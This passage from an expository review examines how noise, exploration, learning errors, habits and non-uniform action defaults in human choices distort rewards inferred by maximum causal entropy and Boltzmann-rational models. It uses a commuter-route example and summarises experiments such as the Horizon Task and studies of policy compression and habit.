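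Computational noise may also conflict with the maximum causal entropy model's assumption that a driver knows exactly how random their later choices will be. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments in which people judged the average tilt of a set of striped patches. They concluded that people allow for noise in what they see but not for noise in how they combine it. If people planning a journey likewise ignore their own future miscalculations, the Boltzmann-rational model would describe their expectations better. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because judging striped patches is very different from planning a journey.

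### Errors that are not independent

Yes-or-no choices reveal little about the exact distribution of the noise, because different distributions can produce very similar choice probabilities. Researchers therefore often study repeated estimates. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people heard or saw a three-second interval, then tried to press a key at that interval 1,000 times without feedback.

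Most changes from one interval to the next were small, but a few were huge, so their distribution had what statisticians call *heavy tails*. If the noise had followed the normal distribution (the usual bell curve), the changes would have too. Changes rare enough to be three standard deviations from the average in a normal distribution were actually about five standard deviations from it.

The errors were also correlated over time. People who pressed too late tended to keep pressing late for a while, and traces of these drifts lasted for many presses. Large changes also tended to follow large changes, in either direction. Researchers have found similarly long-lasting correlations in response times on various tasks, and these sometimes explained more of the variation than the experimental conditions did.

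Sanborn and colleagues suggest that all this happens because the mind deals with uncertainty by considering one hypothesis at a time and moving between nearby ones. Someone who sees a spotted animal might first think of a cheetah and then consider a leopard. If the leopard is more probable, they switch to it. Otherwise, they switch with a probability equal to the leopard's probability divided by the cheetah's. Over many steps, they spend time on each hypothesis in proportion to its probability. Statisticians use the same procedure, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, for problems too large to calculate exactly.

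Each hypothesis is close to the previous one, so successive estimates resemble each other. A version that runs several searches at once, some ranging more widely, also makes occasional large jumps. This version reproduces the long correlations and some of the heavy tails. In a task where people predicted prices, it fitted the great majority of participants better than models without sampling.

On this account, the temperature would partly reflect how long someone thinks. Suppose each hypothesis a driver considers favours the motorway with probability 0.7. A driver who acts on the first hypothesis takes the motorway 70% of the time. A driver who considers nine independent hypotheses and follows the majority takes it 90% of the time, even though the roads and the driver's preferences are the same. Considering nine hypotheses that resemble each other would raise the figure less. Sanborn and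 colleagues use this idea to explain why time pressure makes people more random.

This explanation of estimates is promising, but it does not yet cover choices based on preference, the kind that matters for inferring rewards. The best evidence for long correlations also comes from tapping and other estimates. When people try to produce random sequences, the dependence is different, in that they repeat themselves too rarely, even with only two options. Drivers who deliberately vary their route may therefore switch roads more often than if they chose by coin toss, while drivers whose judgement drifts may stay with one road for days.

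### Effects on frequencies and on sequences

Noise that depends on the type of choice changes how often people take each action, so it can distort the inferred reward. Suppose the earlier driver, for whom a toll is as bad as 10 extra minutes of driving, makes mistakes at the rates found with gambles. If two free roads differ by 5 minutes, the log-odds of taking the faster one are 4.4. A toll road that saves 15 minutes is also better by the equivalent of 5 minutes, but the log-odds of taking it are only 1.8.

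A model with one temperature estimates from the free roads that each minute is worth 0.88 in log-odds. The driver takes the toll road less often than this value predicts, so the model raises its estimate of the toll to the equivalent of 13 minutes. If the toll road saves only 5 minutes, the driver should decline it, and does so with log-odds of 1.8. The model's estimate of the toll is then only 7 minutes. How much the driver appears to dislike tolls therefore depends on which junctions are in the record. With equal numbers of both kinds of toll junction, the two errors cancel.

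Heavy-tailed noise could also change how often people choose each option, mainly when one is much better. Suppose the noise in a comparison followed the Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, and was scaled so that people chose the better option 73% of the time when it was better by 1, as they would under the softmax rule. They would then reject an option that is better by 5 about 7% of the time, compared with 0.7% under softmax. People rarely make mistakes in dominance pairs, which suggests that noise this extreme is not common in easy choices.

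Errors can be correlated across choices without changing how often a person makes each choice. Suppose a driver passes two junctions, each with a toll road that saves time. On half of all mornings the driver is in a hurry and takes both toll roads, and on the other half takes neither. This driver pays one toll per trip on average, as does a driver who tosses a coin at each junction. Fitting the maximum causal entropy model gives the same weights for both drivers, under which the time saved exactly offsets the toll. The model correctly predicts how often the first driver takes each toll road, but it also predicts that this driver will pay exactly one toll on half of all mornings, which never happens. The weights are a fair average over mornings, but they don't describe what the driver wants on any particular morning.

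Correlation also makes a record less informative than it looks. If the driver's mood lasts for a working week and determines the route, 100 mornings contain only 20 independent choices. An analyst who treats them as 100 independent choices will be too confident in the estimated weights, even if the estimates are correct on average.

Correlated errors do change frequencies at junctions that the driver reaches only by mistake. Suppose a driver is half asleep on one morning in ten, and on those mornings misses the turn for the motorway and then the first road back. The driver reaches that second junction only on those mornings, and goes deeper into the housing estate every time. A model with independent errors, fitted to this record, will assign enough value to something in the estate to justify the trip.

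## Exploration and learning during the demonstrations

A driver may also turn into the housing estate on purpose, to see where it leads. The maximum causal entropy model in its usual form doesn't account for this kind of exploration, because it assumes that the driver knew the rewards and the transition probabilities before the record began. That assumption is false for anyone who has just moved to a city or is still finding out what they like.

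### Why entropy is not curiosity

The entropy term does not fill this gap. It makes the model's driver try every road now and then, but how often the driver tries a road does not depend on how much there is to learn from it.

Suppose a newcomer knows that the motorway takes 20 minutes. The river road takes either 15 minutes every day or 30 minutes every day, and the newcomer thinks the two are equally likely. Trying the river road once therefore takes 22.5 minutes on average, 2.5 more than the motorway. If it turns out to be faster, it saves 5 minutes on every later trip. With ten trips to go, trying the river road first and then keeping to the faster road saves 20 minutes in total on average. With one trip to go, trying it adds 2.5 minutes on average and there are no later trips on which to save time. A sensible newcomer therefore explores on the first morning but not on the last.

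If each minute has a reward of −0.4 and the model uses the average times, the river road's total reward is 1 lower than the other road's, so the model predicts that the driver will take it 27% of the time. This prediction is the same on the first morning and the last, and would be the same even after 500 trips, because the model does not represent what the driver has learned.

A researcher can fix part of this by adding the driver's beliefs to the state. Ordinary planning then values the first trip on the river road correctly, because that trip leads to a state in which the driver knows more. A driver who finds that the road takes 30 minutes will use it only 2% of the time. But the choice becomes more predictable only because the known gap between the roads has grown. If a driver learns that two roads are exactly equal, the entropy bonus stays at 0.69 on every later trip, even though there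 is nothing left to learn.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the Boltzmann-rational model, describing it as a model of people's inability to optimise, not of learning or exploration. The paper adds that the model could describe exploration if its parameter beta rose without limit over time, so that choices became less and less random.

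### The Horizon Task

To see how people explore, an experimenter has to change the value of information while keeping the rest of the choice the same. Wilson, Geana and colleagues did this in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014) by varying how many choices participants had left.

In the Horizon Task, people play a series of games with two slot machines. Each machine pays between 1 and 100 points, varying around an average that stays fixed during the game, and one machine's average is always higher. The computer chooses the machine for the first four plays. People then choose freely, once in a short game and six times in a long one. They know from the start which kind of game they are playing.

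The analysis uses only the first free choice. What people learn from that choice can improve five more choices in a long game, but it is useless in a short game, which ends after that choice.

In some games, the computer plays one machine three times and the other once. People learn more by choosing the machine they have seen only once, so choosing it more often in long games than in short ones counts as directed exploration. In the other games, people see each machine played twice. Neither machine is more informative, and the best strategy is to choose the one that has paid more on average so far. Choosing the one that has paid less more often in long games than in short ones counts as random exploration.

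Wilson and colleagues found both. The maximum causal entropy model predicts neither if we assume people already know the average payoffs. Whichever machine they play now, the same two machines will be available afterwards, so the soft value of the rest of the game is the same for both choices and cancels out. The odds on the first free choice should therefore be the same in long games as in short ones. Adding beliefs to the state would help the model explain directed exploration, but it wouldn't obviously explain why people choose the lower-paying machine more often in long games when both machines are equally informative.

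Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, analysed data from 46 people and found that the temperature, or the noise in their choices, was slightly more than twice as high in long games as in short ones. Someone who picks the better machine 73% of the time in a short game would pick it only about 61% of the time in a long game, for the same difference in points. An analyst who kept the temperature fixed would conclude that people care less than half as much about points in long games as in short ones. Yet people play both kinds of game for the same points, and their choices are more variable in long games, where they have more points left to win.

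### Identical choices, minutes apart

The extra variability in long games may come from people responding consistently to something the analyst has left out, such as the order in which the points arrived, rather than from randomness. Someone who gives extra weight to the latest payoff will sometimes choose the machine with the lower average, and will look inconsistent to an analyst who compares only averages.

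Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, gave students the same choice twice, several minutes apart so that they would not notice the repetition. They recruited 80 students and excluded 15 who did no better than chance by the end of the long games, though including them did not change the main results. The remaining 65 students played about 154 games each on average, including about 65 pairs in which the four dictated plays and their payoffs were identical.

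The test compares the rate at which the two choices differ to two extreme predictions. If the four payoffs fully determine the choice, people will choose the same machine both times. If the variability is purely random and independent, the formula for repeated gambles applies, and the two choices will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is now the chance of choosing the lower-paying machine. Wang and Wilson calculated p separately for each difference in average payoff and each split of the dictated plays, because people make more mistakes when the machines' average payoffs are close.

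People fell between the two predictions in both kinds of game and under both splits. They were inconsistent, but less often than independent randomness implies. They were more inconsistent in long games than in short ones, so at least some of the extra variability there was not a fixed response to the payoffs.

To measure the two parts, Wang and Wilson fitted a model in which people choose according to the sign of

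ΔR + A·ΔI + b + n_fixed + n_random

Here ΔR is the difference in average payoff between the right and left machines, ΔI shows which machine is more informative, A is the bonus for information, and b is a preference for one side of the screen. The first noise term is fixed across both games of a pair, and the second is drawn at random each time. The random noise was two to three times the size of the fixed noise. The payoffs accounted for 14% of the variance and the random noise for the other 86%. Both kinds of noise grew by similar proportions in long games.

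The 86% random share is an upper bound and the 14% predictable share is a lower bound, because the method counts as random everything that does not depend on the four payoffs. That includes where people looked, whether they were fidgeting, and what they remembered from the previous game, all of which could have affected the choice in a perfectly predictable way.

The fitting method also underestimates the predictable share. When Wang and Wilson applied it to simulated data, it underestimated the fixed noise by about 32% but got the random noise almost exactly right. A rough correction would raise the predictable share from 14% to about a quarter. The 14% is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%, so it is a best estimate of the lower bound, and the true share could be smaller.

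The result partly supports models with real randomness, including maximum causal entropy. Most of the variability did not repeat when the situation did, so no extra feature describing the payoffs could have predicted it. But the two choices were slightly dependent, whereas the softmax rule treats them as independent. This matters for inferring rewards because, if a researcher records the same situation many times, the random part of the variability averages out, while the fixed part recurs and looks like a preference. The experiment also can't distinguish random errors from hidden payoffs that change between games, since both would make people answer differently the second time.

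### A weaker signal or more noise

People might choose more variably in long games because they decide hastily, because their judgements are noisier, or because they give less weight to the points. Feng and colleagues compared these explanations using a *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers evidence bit by bit and chooses when the total reaches a threshold. Each bit of evidence is a signal, which depends on the difference between the options, plus random noise.

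A weaker signal, more noise and a lower threshold can all produce exactly the same choice frequencies, so choices alone cannot separate them. Response times help because people answer faster with a lower threshold, which requires less evidence, but usually take longer to reach the threshold with a weaker signal. People were mostly slower in long games. In the fitted model, the strength of the signal relative to the noise fell to about 65% of its level in short games, whereas the threshold fell only to about 93%. Multiplying these gives 60%, but the choices imply a fall to about 44%, so the two changes leave part of the effect unexplained.

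The mechanism may also differ between people. Older adults do less random exploration, and *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* attributes this to the threshold instead.

Response times cannot show whether the signal is weaker or the noise is stronger, because only their ratio affects behaviour. Wang and Wilson argue for a weaker signal. If people give less weight to the difference in points, everything else that affects the choice, including both kinds of noise, matters more in the same proportion. That matches the similar growth Wang and Wilson found in both kinds. This evidence is indirect, since anything else that scaled both kinds of noise together would produce the same result, and they say that settling the question would require measuring brain activity.

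If they are right, people who explore at random temporarily give less weight to points, even though points are what they want. A maximum causal entropy model fitted to their first choices would describe that weighting accurately. But we would be wrong to conclude that they want points less, because giving points less weight in one choice can help them earn more over the whole game.

### Learning noise

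Someone who always tries to choose the best option can still look like an explorer if they make mistakes while learning. After each payoff, a learner revises their estimate of the option:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payoff − old estimate) + error

The last term is *learning noise*, a kind of computational noise. Suppose someone expects 50 points from one of two machines and gets 70. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new estimate should be 60, but learning noise might make it 56. If the person's estimate for the other machine is 58, they will switch to it while trying to choose the better one. An analyst who assumes perfect learning will attribute the switch to exploration.

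*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (Lee, Rouault and Wyart, 2023) builds on earlier evidence that learning noise accounts for a substantial part of the variability in people's choices. According to the paper, that earlier work found that people explore little or not at all when they can also see the reward the other option would have given. This makes sense if people explore to get information, since here they learn about the other option without choosing it.

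Lee and colleagues recruited 400 people in two groups and kept the 296 who performed better than chance in every condition. Each person chose repeatedly between two options under three conditions. In the reference condition, each option's average payoff stayed fixed within a round. In the second condition, the averages also stayed fixed, but individual payoffs were a less reliable guide to which option was better. In the third, volatile condition, the averages drifted, so the better option could become the worse one.

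The researchers then fitted a model with learning noise, whose typical size grew with how surprising each payoff was, and a softmax rule for choices. Fitting people's behaviour required both. In the volatile condition, learning noise fell and the choice temperature rose. In the second condition, neither differed significantly from the reference condition. Both results held in the second group.

Simulations suggest why learning noise and choice temperature moved in opposite directions. When averages drift, each payoff carries important information, so imprecise learning does more harm. Trying the other option does less harm, because it may have become the better one. People adjusted so that the loss from each kind of noise stayed about the same. In both of the harder conditions, learning noise reduced their advantage over random choice by roughly 12%, and choice temperature reduced it by roughly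 4%.

A model with a single temperature has to combine these opposite changes into one number. Its softmax rule also draws new noise at every choice, so it misses that an error in learning lasts until the person tries the option again. In the fitted data, people with higher choice temperatures switched between options much more often, but people with more learning noise switched slightly less.

Learning noise can therefore produce steady behaviour that looks like a firm preference. Suppose a driver concludes from a bad jam that the river road usually takes 28 minutes, when it usually takes 22. If the motorway takes 24, the driver will avoid the river road and never discover the mistake. The maximum causal entropy model assumes the driver knows the true times, so it can explain months of avoidance only by giving something about the river road a negative reward.

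People may not allow for this kind of error either. Lee and colleagues tested versions of their model in which people became less certain of an estimate to allow for their own learning noise, and these versions fitted worse. This agrees with the experiments on striped patches, in which people ignored the noise in their own calculations.

In all of these experiments, people made hundreds of quick choices between slot machines to earn points, so the researchers knew what each option was worth. We don't know how much of a real driver's variability comes from exploration or learning noise, though both should matter less for someone with years of experience, like the Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

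### When a learner's choices look like preferences

Suppose a newcomer spends 20 mornings learning the roads. They take the river road, which turns out to be the worse one, on 30% of those mornings and never afterward. Their preferences about routes stay the same throughout.

At temperature 1, the first 20 mornings imply a value gap of log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, but this estimate depends on which mornings are recorded.

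| Mornings in the record | Trips on the river road | Inferred value gap |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 6 | 0.85 |
| First 100 | 6 | 2.75 |
| First 1,000 | 6 | 5.11 |
| Any later than the 20th | 0 | No finite value |

The first of these numbers reflects how much the driver explored, and the next two mostly reflect how long the researcher kept recording, so none of them measures how much the driver prefers the motorway. The model reproduces the overall frequency in each record exactly, but its predictions can still be badly wrong. Fitted to the first 20 mornings, it predicts that the driver will take the river road on 30% of future mornings.

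The error can also distort a feature's weight. Suppose the river road takes 10 minutes longer, and the driver's choices between familiar roads show that each extra minute lowers the reward by 0.2. The motorway's reward should then be higher by 2, but the first 20 mornings imply a gap of only 0.85. To fit both, the model must assign 1.15 of reward to something the river road has and the motorway lacks, such as scenery. A navigation service using these weights would send the driver on scenic detours of almost six minutes, though the driver may never have cared about the view.

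Directed exploration can even reverse the apparent preference. If the newcomer takes the river road on four of the first five mornings because they know less about it, the model infers that the river road is better by 1.39.

### Modelling a demonstrator who is still learning

The obvious remedy is to model the learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer who tries to infer the true reward from a learner's choices, without seeing the rewards that follow them. In one of their examples, a service recommends films to someone who is still discovering which films they like. What the observer can infer depends on what they assume about the learner, and the paper considers two possibilities.

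The first is a *no-regret learner*. When the same options come up every time, regret is the extra reward the learner would have earned by always choosing the best one. A no-regret learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as the learner makes more choices. This is a very weak assumption about how people learn, and the newcomer who gives up the river road after six trips satisfies it.

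The observer can find out which option is best from such a learner but, in general, nothing more. The observer can do almost as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's latest choice is the best one. To show that the observer can't learn more in general, Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner who chooses the same option every time. This learner has no regret whether that option is the only good one or all the options are equally good. No method can be close to the truth in both cases, however long the record is. In the newcomer's case, the observer can tell from the record that the motorway is better, but not by how much.

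The second possibility is a learner who follows the softmax rule at every step, using their current estimates of the values. If the total error in these estimates grows more slowly than the number of choices, the observer can estimate the rewards from how often the learner has chosen each option over the whole record, by taking logarithms and dividing by beta. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this method, which shrinks on average as the record gets longer because the early choices make up less of it, though the bound is weak when the learner rarely chooses some option. They prove a similar result for problems with several states, where the observer recovers the values of actions instead of the rewards.

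This method produced the second and third rows of the table, where the estimate kept rising. It fails there because it assumes a softmax learner, who never gives up a worse option entirely. If the motorway were better by 2 and the temperature were 1, such a learner would keep taking the river road on 12% of mornings. The observer estimates the size of the gap from these lasting mistakes. People do keep making mistakes in repeated choices between described gambles, so the assumption has some basis. But the method also needs a known and constant temperature, and in the experiments with slot machines the temperature changed with the number of choices left and with how quickly payoffs drifted. Letting the temperature fall as the person learns would be more realistic, but the observer would then have to know how quickly it falls.

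Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect softmax learner would need perfect estimates of the values, which real people do not have. They also leave open whether their results hold when rewards vary randomly, as a commuter's travel times do. The paper proves theorems and does not test either kind of learner against data from people. It also describes an earlier model by Chan and colleagues (2019), in which a robot assists a person who is learning to choose between options with unknown payoffs. That model makes stronger assumptions about how the person learns, and its results concern helping the person rather than inferring the reward.

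In neuroscience, *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (2020) addresses a related problem. It estimates an animal's learning rule from its choices during training, with a separate term for learning noise. The experimenter decides what to reward, so only the learning rule is unknown. Someone observing a newcomer knows neither the reward nor the learning rule. If the newcomer stops taking the river road, they may have learned that it is slow, or they may have known this all along and grown tired of the view.

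Discarding the first few weeks of the record avoids having to model the learning, but it also removes the only trips on the river road, so we can't estimate the size of the preference. Recording what the driver experienced would be more useful. If the six trips on the river road took 35 minutes each, the driver probably gave it up because it was slow. If they took 15 minutes, while the motorway took 20, the driver probably dislikes something else about the road.

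## Habit, repetition and the uniform default

A driver who learned the roads years ago may take the motorway mostly out of habit. The maximum causal entropy model leaves out habit. Because its default is uniform, it predicts an even split between two equally good roads, even if the driver has taken one a thousand times and the other never. A rival theory, policy compression, keeps the exponential form of the softmax rule but replaces the uniform default with how often the person chooses each action overall.

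### The effort of using the situation

Policy compression starts from the idea that it takes effort to let actions depend on the state. The theory measures this effort by the *mutual information* between states and actions, which is how much knowing the state reduces an observer's uncertainty about the action:

I(S; A) = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ P(a | s) log [P(a | s) / P(a)]

Here P(s) is how often state s occurs, and P(a), the default action distribution, is how often the person takes action a over all states together. If half of all mornings are wet, and a driver takes the river road on those and the motorway on the rest, the mutual information is 1 bit. It is 0 for a driver who takes the motorway every day, and also 0 for one who tosses a coin every day to choose the route, because neither pays attention to the weather. But causal entropy gives the coin-tosser the largest possible bonus and the driver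 with the fixed route none.

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, model a person who earns as much as possible while keeping the mutual information under some limit. As in the derivation of maximum causal entropy, the limit turns into a price, and the person maximises β times the expected reward minus the mutual information. A person with a higher limit has a larger β. In a single state, this means choosing probabilities that maximise

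Σₐ P(a | s) [β Q(s, a) − log P(a | s) + log P(a)]

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s. Without the last term, this would be value plus entropy. By the same argument as for maximum causal entropy, the expression in square brackets has to be the same for every action at the maximum. (Shifting probability from one action to another changes P(a) slightly, but the effects of that on the mutual information cancel.) Therefore

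P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a) + log P(a))

If P(a) is uniform, the new term is the same for every action and drops out, leaving the softmax rule. Otherwise, the two rules differ most when β is small. As β approaches zero, a person following the softmax rule chooses uniformly at random, while a person with a compressed policy does what they usually do. Matějka and McKay's formula for costly information has the same form.

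The default and the policy depend on each other, so they have to be worked out together. Suppose the motorway is better by 2 on four mornings out of five, the river road is better by 2 on the fifth, and β is 1. Under the softmax rule, the driver takes the better road 88% of the time on both kinds of morning. Under policy compression, the driver takes the motorway on 98% of mornings when it is better and still on 53% when it is worse, which averages to 89% of all mornings.

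Both drivers take the better road on 88% of all mornings, but the second needs only 0.19 bits of information about each morning, while the first needs 0.32. If the gap between the roads were 1 instead of 2, the second driver would stop checking and take the motorway every day. An analyst who fitted the softmax rule only to mornings when the river road was better would conclude that the motorway was slightly better on those mornings, when it was worse by 2.

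### Experiments with pictures and keys

Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people recruited online. In each of three tasks, they saw one of three pictures at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys was likely to earn a reward.

Their second task is the most direct test of the uniform default. One key, the shared key, always earned a reward, whichever picture was on the screen. For two of the pictures, a second key always earned one too. Anyone who knew this and had a uniform default should have pressed the two keys equally often for those pictures. People preferred the shared key, with effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.34 for the two pictures. An effect size of 0.31 means the average preference was 0.31 times the standard deviation between people, so if preferences follow a bell curve, about five people in eight leaned towards the shared key. In a control condition without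 a shared key, people had no such preference.

Incomplete learning might explain part of this result. The instructions mentioned that a picture could have more than one right key, but people who had found a key that always worked had little reason to look for another.

The first task avoids this problem by looking at mistakes. One picture appeared 90 times and the other two 30 times each, so people pressed the right key for the common picture most often. When they pressed a wrong key for one of the rarer pictures, they favoured that key over the other wrong key, although both were equally likely to earn a reward. The effect sizes were only 0.25 and 0.15.

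In the third task, two of the three pictures shared a correct key, and Lai and Gershman cut the time allowed for each response from two seconds to one. People then pressed the shared key more often for the picture where it was wrong (an effect size of 0.32). They did not make the corresponding mistake, pressing a less common key, more often for the other two pictures. A higher temperature would have made both kinds of mistake more frequent. Time pressure seems to have pushed people towards what they usually did, not simply towards randomness.

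These effects are consistent but small, and they concern a few minutes of key presses. Many versions of policy compression, which differ in how β changes during learning, had nearly the same score on a standard measure of fit, so Lai and Gershman chose between them by comparing simulated learning with people's actual learning. The evidence therefore supports a non-uniform default more strongly than it supports any one account of how people set β. Most people also earned less than they could have for the amount of information they used, so they had other biases or errors that the theory does not explain.

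Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, gave people more actions to choose from, using six pictures and seven keys. For each picture, one key earned 1 point and five others each lost 0.18 points. The seventh, a safety key, earned 0.2 points whatever the picture. Someone who ignored the pictures would do best by always pressing the safety key, since pressing one of the other keys at random earns about 0.02 points on average.

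The 75 people in the analysis had two seconds, one second or half a second to respond. With less time, they pressed the safety key more often and used fewer different keys. A higher temperature would have made them use more keys, because it spreads choices more evenly over all seven. But explaining the result doesn't require a penalty for using information. People who did not have time to recognise the picture would have been right to press the safety key, and a maximum causal entropy model that included their uncertainty about the picture could predict this too.

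Thirteen of the 75 participants earned less than they would have by always pressing the safety key. Liu and Gershman suggest that these people misjudged what the keys were worth, which is an error in learning rather than a way of saving effort.

People may also repeat whole sequences of actions, not just single actions. In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues, 2025), 70 people had six seconds to move a character four steps across a grid and collect as close to a target number of points as possible. The targets and the layout kept changing, so repeating the same four moves was often not the best choice. The model counts how often a person has used each sequence, regardless of what it earned, and multiplies a default based on these counts by a term based on value. This combination explained people's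 choices better than value alone, though the strength of the bias toward repetition varied considerably between people. The researchers had encouraged repetition by marking one sequence on the screen and sometimes giving a bonus for using it.

A default over whole sequences of actions violates the assumption that the noise at each step is independent, because a driver who starts on the usual route out of habit will tend to finish it.

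### Habit without value

Policy compression predicts a preference for actions that are common across all situations, and it treats this preference as a good use of limited effort. A driver might favour motorways everywhere, for example. Psychologists, however, usually use "habit" to mean a response to a particular cue, which can persist when its result is no longer worth having. Out of habit, a driver might turn left at the bakery even when they meant to go somewhere else.

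Many researchers have modelled habits as the result of past rewards. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in 2019 that repetition alone can form a habit, because taking an action makes a person more likely to take it again whatever the outcome. In a separate chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace this idea back to William James and other early psychologists. If they are right, inferring rewards from behaviour is harder, because a strong habit may not be evidence even of what used to be rewarding. A driver, for example, could have got used to a route during a year of roadworks that left only one road open.

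Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested the idea by varying how often people chose an option separately from how much it paid. In one task, no option paid anything. In general, the more often people had chosen an option during several days of training, the stronger their habit was in a later test, which supports the view that habits can form without reward. However, people who seemed habitual in one task did not reliably seem so in the others, and the results were unrelated to the habits people reported in everyday life, so it is unclear how much these tasks reveal about everyday habits such as driving to work.

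The standard test of habit, called *outcome devaluation*, comes from research on rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. The rat presses less if its training was moderate, but keeps pressing if its training was long. The method has proved much harder to use with people.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five failed attempts. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 practice trials and others 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students that it would give no more shocks. If practice creates habits, the students with more practice should have kept pressing the useless pedal more often, but they did not. The other four experiments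 also found no effect of longer training, and two of them were attempts to repeat the only published success.

Perhaps a laboratory session is too short and too strange to create a habit. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) gave people a phone game they could open at any time to dig for gold worth real money. On the third day for some people and the tenth for others, the game showed a message that their warehouse was full, so opening the game again that day would cost them gold and earn nothing. According to the fitted model, people with short training then opened the game about 12% as often as on the day before, compared with 23% and 28% in the two groups with longer training.

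This is the best evidence here that longer training makes people less sensitive to what an action earns. Even so, most people in every group largely stopped taking the action. The result also depends on the analysis, since the researchers' preplanned measure of how much each person adjusted averaged almost the same after short and long training (0.47 and 0.45).

Some apparent habits are preferences that the experimenter has failed to change. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that a person who has eaten enough crisps may still want to win some for later. They used money instead of food, and devalued an outcome by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habit-like behaviour than one day did. Such behaviour was rare, and more common among students who had misunderstood the change. The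 researchers also reanalysed two earlier experiments with food and found that people were more likely to seem habitual if the food still appealed to them. An experimenter who is wrong about what people want can therefore mistake a preference for a habit, and a model with a uniform default can make the opposite mistake.

Habits are easier to see when people have to respond very quickly. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019), Hardwick and colleagues trained 22 people for four days, with 4,000 trials each, to press one of four keys for each of four symbols. They then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, people learned the new rule about as quickly as they did without the four days of practice. But when they had to respond about 300 to 600 milliseconds after the symbol appeared, they often pressed the old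 key. In the first 300 milliseconds in which an accurate response was possible, the old key's share of responses was 25 percentage points higher than after minimal practice.

Hardwick and colleagues conclude that people prepare the habitual response first and replace it with the intended one if they have time. Another 14 people, who practised for 20 days, gave the habitual response by mistake even more often under time pressure. The researchers attribute this mostly to people preparing the old response sooner, which leaves more time when they can give it by mistake.

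How well time pressure reveals habits depends on the test. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same six days of training and then different tests. The group that had to switch to a new response made far fewer habitual errors when given more time. Extra time did not reduce habitual errors in the group that had to hold back a response whose outcome had lost its value. A small effect in the expected direction appeared there only after the researchers allowed for a general tendency not to respond under time pressure.

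The laboratory evidence of habit is strongest for responses that take about half a second, as in a fast computer game. Drivers usually have longer to decide on a turn, so the key-press experiments don't show how strongly habit affects their routes.

### When a default looks like a preference

Suppose a driver's default is 80% motorway and 20% river road, the temperature is 1, and the default stays fixed. The odds of taking the motorway are 4 to 1, multiplied by the exponential of how much more the driver values it than the river road. If the driver values the roads equally, they take the motorway 80% of the time. A maximum causal entropy model with a uniform default can fit these choices only by assigning the motorway a value ln 4 (about 1.39) higher. If the driver actually prefers the river road by ln 4, the preference cancels the default and the choices split evenly, so the model assigns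 both roads the same value.

| What the driver values | Trips on the motorway | What the model infers |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway better by 1.39 | 94% | Motorway better by 2.77 |
| Both equal | 80% | Motorway better by 1.39 |
| River road better by 0.69 | 67% | Motorway better by 0.69 |
| River road better by 1.39 | 50% | Both equal |
| River road better by 2.77 | 20% | River road better by 1.39 |

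The inferred gap is always wrong by 1.39 in favour of the motorway. Whenever the driver prefers the river road by less than that, the model wrongly infers a preference for the motorway.

The error can distort a feature's weight. Suppose both roads take the same time, but the motorway charges a toll that lowers the driver's reward by 1. With the 80/20 default, the driver still takes the motorway 60% of the time. If the toll is the only feature, the model gives it a weight of +0.39, which implies that the driver enjoys paying tolls. If that weight were used to recommend routes in another city, it would favour toll roads for a driver who would prefer to avoid them.

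The error is constant because, as Levine showed, any default can be written as part of the reward. At temperature T, a default that gives action a probability P(a) acts exactly like an extra reward of T log P(a) for that action. This also holds for sequences of choices, even with a separate default at each junction, because the extra reward carries into the soft values. A researcher therefore can't tell a default from a reward by collecting data from more mornings on the same roads, or by testing predictions on mornings left out of the fit.

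Liu and Gershman mention a family of models that penalize people for departing from a fixed default, which is usually uniform. Even with a uniform default, this penalty gives different soft values from the reward for entropy in the maximum causal entropy model. If a junction leads to two roads worth 0 and the default is 50% for each, its soft value is log(½ + ½) = 0, instead of 0.69 under maximum causal entropy. A person with this penalty therefore gains nothing from a second road that is just as good as the first. Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model gives the same result when κ equals 1.

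To expose a default, a researcher has to change the setting in a way that separates the action from the driver's history with it. Raising the toll won't help, because it lowers the log-odds of taking the motorway by the same amount whether the extra 1.39 comes from liking the motorway or from the default.

A researcher can test whether the default comes from policy compression by changing how often the motorway is the right choice on the driver's other trips. Suppose the driver's children move to a school by the river, and most of those trips now use the river road. Under policy compression, the default probability of the motorway falls, so the driver should start taking it to work less often, even though the commute is the same. A driver who took the motorway because they liked it would carry on as before. Lai and Gershman made this kind of change in their first task, where the two conditions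 differed only in how often each picture appeared.

A researcher can test for a habit tied to a cue by swapping the outcomes of two actions, as Hardwick and colleagues did with their keys. Suppose a new road layout moves the motorway entrance from the right of a junction to the left. A driver who likes the motorway will now turn left, while a driver with a habit of turning right will sometimes still turn right, especially in a hurry.

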